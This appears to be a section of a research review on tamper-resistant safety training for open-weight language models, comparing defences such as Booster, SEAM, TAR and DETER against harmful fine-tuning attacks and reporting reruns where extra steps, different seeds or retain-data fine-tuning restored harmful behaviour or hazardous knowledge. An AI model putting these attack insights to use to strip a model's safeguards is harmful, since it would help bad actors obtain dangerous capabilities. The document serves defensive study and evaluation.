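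In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues had already tried the combination. With 500 refusal examples for defensive training, harmful answers averaged 62.1% for Vaccine, 45.1% for Booster and 41.2% for both together. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, put the two into a single update, which they call VaccineBooster:

*g*(safe, with shifted activations) + λ [*g*(harmful) − *g*(harmful, after one simulated step)]

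Llama-2-7B was attacked with 500 harmful examples and tested on ten harmful requests. OpenAI's moderation tool scored the answers, with lower scores meaning safer content.

| Defence | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack | Moderation score after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaccineBooster | 100% | 20% | 0.315 |
| Vaccine only | 100% | 30% | 0.411 |
| Booster only | 100% | 50% | 0.401 |

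Akram and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which shifting activations makes content safer and Booster's penalty preserves refusals. They call it only an observed pattern, and the evidence is thin. The difference between 20% and 50% is three requests. When they retrained VaccineBooster with identical settings, it refused 40%, so chance alone changed the result by two requests.

It is also unclear how much Booster contributed. The default λ was 0.001, while Huang and colleagues used 5, so the penalty was 5,000 times weaker for gradients of the same size. The "Booster only" model may have been close to one with plain refusal training, but the experiment didn't include a plain model to check this against. The earlier test, where the gain over Booster was about four points, is still the better evidence for combining the methods.

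### Setting harmful and benign gradients against each other

SEAM doesn't try to slow harmful learning as such. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, wanted every step towards harmful answers to be a step away from general competence. Let *g*ₕ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*ᵦ the gradient on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them:

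cos(*g*ₕ, *g*ᵦ) = *g*ₕ · *g*ᵦ / (‖*g*ₕ‖ ‖*g*ᵦ‖)

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small step of size η along −*g*ₕ lowers the harmful loss by about η‖*g*ₕ‖² and raises the ordinary loss by about −η *g*ₕ · *g*ᵦ. Suppose η is 0.01, the harmful gradient has length 2, the ordinary gradient has length 1, and the cosine is −0.5. The harmful loss falls by about 0.04 and the ordinary loss rises by about 0.01. At that rate, lowering the harmful loss by 4 would raise the ordinary loss by 1.

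SEAM also raises the harmful loss, using the logarithmic version of negative cross-entropy described earlier, because the further the attacker has to reduce that loss, the more the attack damages the model. A high starting loss is therefore useful to SEAM, though it was of little use to TAR. The third part of the objective is ordinary training on refusals, without which the released model performs at close to chance.

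Minimising the cosine requires second derivatives. SEAM estimates them much as Booster does, by moving the weights a short distance, recomputing each gradient and dividing the change in the gradient by the distance. A shorter distance reduces the theoretical error but increases rounding error. A distance of 0.001 worked, while distances of 0.000001 and of 0.01 or more weakened the defence or damaged the model.

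#### Resistance first, then collapse

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM mainly on Llama-2-7B. Before any attack, the model trained with SEAM averaged 50.8% on four general tests, down only slightly from the original's 51.6%, and it learned most harmless tasks about as well as the original. The next table shows a harder test, in which the defender trained on seven of BeaverTails' fourteen categories of harm and the attacker used the others. Harmfulness is a classifier's score out of 100, and ability is the average on the general tests.

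| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness, ability | SEAM: harmfulness, ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0, 51.6 | 3.8, 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1, 51.9 | 11.7, 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5, 50.2 | 1.5, 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2, 49.1 | 0.0, 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6, 48.8 | 0.0, 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5, 48.9 | 0.0, 26.6 |

Attacks at high learning rates make the model collapse as intended, reducing its ability almost to chance. When Wang and colleagues removed the cosine term, attacks left ability largely intact, so this term does cause the collapse. At a learning rate of 0.00005, though, the model kept most of its ability and still gave almost no harmful answers, so something other than collapse must have protected it, perhaps the refusal training or the raised harmful loss.

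The weakest attack, at 0.00002, was the most successful, but it only just compromised the model by Wang and colleagues' definition, which requires harmfulness above 10 and ability above 30. It produced less than half the harmfulness that it did in the undefended model.

An attacker can try to repair the damage as it occurs by mixing in ordinary data. When 20% of the mixture was harmful, SEAM's harmfulness reached 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and SEAM's ability did not fall. Wang and colleagues also report that SEAM withstood an attacker who added a term to preserve ordinary ability. They leave for future work attacks designed specifically to get around the trap.

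### Whether a one-step penalty only delays learning

Booster controls the slope of the harmful loss at the released weights, but an attacker's fine-tuning soon moves the model away from those weights. Suppose the harmful gradient grows by 10% with each step the attacker takes away from a flat point. Making the initial gradient ten times smaller then delays the attacker by only 24 steps, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. A one-step penalty can delay the attacker longer only if it flattens a wide region, and the formula doesn't require that.

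In Booster's own experiments, it cut harmful answers by a smaller proportion in longer attacks. When customers uploaded 500 examples (1,000 training steps), it cut the rate of harmful answers by 72%, from 13.6% to 3.8%. With 2,500 examples (5,000 steps), it cut the rate by 32%, from 75.3% to 50.9%. The larger uploads also contained more distinct harmful examples, so the extra steps may not be the only reason.

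Zloczower and colleagues tested Booster and five other defences by continuing the attack for up to 3,375 steps on a fixed set of only harmful examples. They used four models and three learning rates, and all 72 runs ended with a more harmful model than the one released. That could happen even with a partly effective defence, but on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, so Booster had at best delayed the attacker in that setting.

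Booster may work better on a mixed dataset. When 90% of the examples are harmless, a weak harmful gradient competes with the gradients of the customer's own task, and training may end before the model learns much from the harmful examples. An attacker who holds the weights can leave out the harmless data and choose when to stop training. In the PATCHER experiments, where the attacker updated every weight, Booster showed no benefit even when most of the data was harmless.

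Simulating more steps seems to help. PATCHER gave little protection when it simulated 50-step attacks. Protection improved quickly as the simulated attacks grew to 300 steps, then levelled off. But a longer simulation may only postpone the same outcome.

SEAM also depends on the released weights, since it makes the gradients of the harmful and ordinary losses oppose each other only at those weights. But it doesn't need to resist the attack indefinitely. If the first few hundred steps destroy the model's general ability, the attacker has to rebuild that ability before the harmful training is useful, and Wang and colleagues found collapsed models extremely hard to restore. SEAM fails if the attacker can find a way to lower the harmful loss without raising the ordinary loss.

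## How well the alternatives hold up under longer and different fine-tuning

Replacing negative cross-entropy has not produced lasting resistance. Other researchers recovered most of the hazardous knowledge from TAR's released model, and models defended with several other losses became almost as harmful as an undefended model after enough fine-tuning. The choice of loss explains only part of this, since one of the better recent results comes from DETER, Glarou and Jaggi's pretraining method, which uses plain gradient ascent with no bound.

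### Repeating the attacks on TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues originally made stronger claims for TAR than they do now, including that it resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested the published biosecurity model in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first posted in December 2024. They reran three of the original attacks five times each with the original code, changing only the random seed.

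The scores Tamirisa and colleagues reported fell within the range of these repeats. But for each of the three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the defended model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions from about 25% to above 60%. The undefended model scores 70.5%. Small changes to the fine-tuning procedure made recovery more consistent. RepNoise had the same weakness, and in some tests the most successful of five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

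The knowledge also came back when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on its retain data, which should not teach anything hazardous. Much of that knowledge must therefore have remained in the model. This fits the weakness of entropy described earlier, that a model can flatten its predictions without losing the underlying knowledge.

TAR's released model had an early loss spike even though its tamper-resistance loss was negative entropy. In the attacks that TAR resisted best, the gradients were extremely large during the first few steps and the loss jumped. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model, and that TAR's protection may depend on this damage. When they kept the early steps stable, the spike mostly disappeared and the loss fell smoothly towards zero.

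This spike probably works differently from the one that negative cross-entropy produces, from which the attacker recovers within a few steps. In TAR's released model, the first updates may leave the weights in such a bad state that the attacker makes little progress for hundreds of steps. That would explain why the attacked model in an earlier section seemed unable to relearn even the ordinary English in biology passages.

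### What the TAR team corrected

One of the two faults Tamirisa and colleagues found in their first release was that one of its retain datasets contained a significant amount of text from the harmful domain, so training partly preserved the knowledge it should have suppressed. Qi and colleagues had already seen a sign of this. The first TAR model scored near chance when they asked the biosecurity questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they used Llama's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the full answers.

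Tamirisa and colleagues cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had this weakness. But Qi and colleagues found that the new biosecurity model was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and had lost ability on a wider range of tasks than the original tests covered.

The second fault was in the training data loader, which replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default. As a result, every data order in the tests was one that the simulated attacks had already used. After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five data orders. In all five runs, the loss stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps, then varied from run to run. They now report results for 500-step attacks averaged over three seeds, which are the TAR results given in earlier sections. The separate run whose loss never fell below 7 in 1,000 steps is best read as one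 possible outcome.

The two teams' findings are compatible because the attacks that Qi and colleagues reran lasted 1,000 steps. But an attacker who holds the weights has no reason to stop at 500 steps.

### Why a loss plateau can mislead

A loss curve can stay level for a while and then drop. Suppose the released model is 0.0001 units from a flat point of the harmful loss, and each fine-tuning step multiplies that distance by 1.02. If the loss is 7 minus the square of the distance, the loss changes as follows:

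| Step | Distance from the flat point | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 7.00 |
| 300 | 0.04 | 7.00 |
| 400 | 0.28 | 6.92 |
| 500 | 2.00 | 3.02 |

Someone who stopped this attack at step 300 would see a level curve. If the model started ten times further from the flat point, the drop would come about 116 steps earlier. Different data orders could have a similar effect by pushing the model away from the flat point at different rates. The runs would then look alike at first and separate later, as TAR's did, although nobody has shown that this is why TAR's runs separated.

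A plateau also doesn't show why the attacker is making no progress. The model may lack the knowledge, its gradients may be tiny, or the first few updates may have damaged it. In the last two cases, a different fine-tuning run might recover the knowledge quickly.

Averaging over repeated runs can hide failures, just as averaging over attacks can. If one run in five scores 60% and the others score 28%, the average is only 34.4%. But an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of scoring 60% at least once, and one who tries ten times has an 89% chance.

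### Testing many defences in the same way

Papers on tamper resistance usually choose their own attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to test 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences, against nine types of tampering. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 while keeping at least 90% of its general ability.

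The published TAR model did somewhat better than the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its worst score was 0.12 lower, and it still refused 38% of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10%. But even before any attack, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Some of its answers were in the wrong format, but a more lenient grader raised the score only to 24%.

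The size of TAR's benefit depends on which model grades the answers. When Hossain and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a smaller model trained for this kind of grading, average harmfulness after malicious attacks was 0.41 for TAR and 0.76 for the undefended model. Some of the difference may arise because the TAR model is less capable. Hossain and colleagues found that small models can look more resistant because their harmful answers are less specific and convincing, even when they refuse about as often as larger ones.

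They also wrote their own versions of seven defences and applied them to three models with about eight billion weights each. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. On two of the models, four other defences, including Booster, stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score. Tuning two of the defences helped mainly against a weakened attack, where tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Against a full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 on every model with either defence, tuned or not.

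#### When TAR does worse than no defence

Two papers reporting results for "TAR" may have tested different methods. Hossain and colleagues warn that one version simulates a single fine-tuning step, whereas the original simulates 64. TAR was less resistant when it was trained against shorter simulated attacks, so a single-step version should be much weaker, and its failure is poor evidence against the original method or the loss it uses.

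TAR can also look worse than no defence when the test does not match the safeguard. Qi and colleagues found that TAR's biosecurity model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama model would have refused. On a refusal test, that model could therefore score below the undefended one before any attack begins, even if it suppresses biosecurity knowledge. TamperBench tests refusals, so it does not measure TAR's resistance on hazardous knowledge, where its original results were strongest.

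When a paper reports that TAR did worse than no defence, readers should check how many steps the researchers simulated, which safeguard they trained, and how the model scored before the attack. None of this explains away the failures Qi and colleagues found, because they tested models the TAR team had published.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the weakness of current defences to how each one represents a future attacker. They reviewed fifteen defences and sorted their objectives into four types.

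| Type of objective | What it tries to secure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Refusals survive limited changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text carry little usable information | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model behaves as intended after a simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Learning harmful answers damages general ability | SEAM, SDD |

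Each objective protects against a limited set of changes to the model, and nothing enforces that protection after release. The defender has to choose a defense first, and the attacker can then look at the weights and decide how long to train.

To test this, Zloczower and colleagues continued one kind of attack on four models and six defences with quite different losses. Vaccine and VAA train the model to refuse while disturbing its activations or weights. Booster penalises progress on harmful data. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and trains the resulting model to give a fixed error message in ordinary conversation. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. The sixth combines negative preference optimisation with training that keeps the result stable under small weight changes.

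Across the 72 runs, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale. In most runs, it rose over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defenses often delayed it only briefly. In one run on Llama-2 defended with Vaccine, fine-tuning raised both harmfulness, from 0.013 to 0.393, and general ability, from 0.451 to 0.537, as an attacker would want.

VAA was the main exception. On Zephyr-7B, its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but the defense had already lowered the model's general ability to 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, VAA ended one run with a harmfulness of 0.241, but ability had fallen from 0.455 to 0.255, so the attacker was left with a much less useful model. CTRAP is designed to cause this kind of collapse but did not reliably do so. In one run on Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521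 while ability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

These results show that avoiding plain negative cross-entropy is not enough, since none of the six defences relies on it as its main loss. They are weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, because the experiment varied the length of the attack but not the range of changes or the number of simulated steps that each defence covered. It also used one harmful dataset and one run per setting, and did not include TAR, MLAC or any defence based on information removal.

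### Suppressing knowledge during pretraining

DETER is applied during pretraining. Its occasional gradient ascent steps use negative cross-entropy as the loss, which has no lower bound, but the ordinary pretraining between these steps could repair damage to general ability. The extra steps added only about 2% to the compute used for pretraining.

The next table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text an attacker needed to match the medical loss of a model pretrained on all the data. Document filtering removes whole medical documents, token filtering removes individual medical tokens, and RMU is the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, applied here after document filtering.

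| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million weights | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from about 3 times to 20 times as the models got larger. The attacker needed more medical text for larger models, but those models had also seen far more text in pretraining, because Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 pretraining tokens per weight. The attack therefore took medical text equal to roughly 0.017% of the pretraining tokens for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest.

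All the models eventually reached the target loss. On medical exam questions, which are closer to what a defender cares about, the token-filtered models had caught up with DETER by the end of the longest attacks. Stronger suppression stopped helping after a point and began to damage general ability. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare DETER with TAR.

### Which failures come from the loss

Researchers can attribute a failure to the loss, or to any other possible cause, only if they change that one factor and keep everything else the same. A few experiments come close to this.

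| Possible cause | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The loss | TAR's outer loss, from clamped negative cross-entropy to negative entropy | Protection spread from the first few simulated steps to all 64 |
| The loss | DETER's suppression loss, from gradient ascent to six alternatives | Gradient ascent gave the best trade-off |
| Short simulated attacks | The length of TAR's inner loop, from 8 steps to 64 | The plateau became higher and lasted longer |
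| Narrow attack variety | The types of attack TAR simulates, by adding one | The score after that type of attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7% |
| Weak evaluation | The random seed, with the same TAR model | The best runs scored above 60% |

The first two rows show opposite results, which suggests that a loss cannot be judged separately from the rest of the training procedure. DETER and the clamped version of TAR also show that a model can gain some resistance without a bound on the loss, and that a bound does not guarantee that resistance will last.

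TAR's inconsistency after 500 steps seems to come more from its short simulated attacks than from its choice of loss. The loss rewards high entropy only during the first 64 steps, so the defence can satisfy the objective and still fail at step 600. A different loss over the same 64 steps would also leave later steps unconstrained. Failures against unfamiliar kinds of fine-tuning suggest instead that the simulated attacks were not varied enough, especially when adding the missing kind to training fixes the failure.

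Weak evaluation can hide any of the other causes, though it does not make a model less resistant. The data-loading fault, for example, meant that TAR was tested on familiar data orders, which made its protection look more general than it was.

The cause is harder to identify when hazardous knowledge returns after fine-tuning on retain data. TAR's simulated attacks may have been too similar, since they always included some harmful text. The loss may also have contributed, because negative entropy is low whenever predictions are flat, whether or not the model has lost the knowledge.
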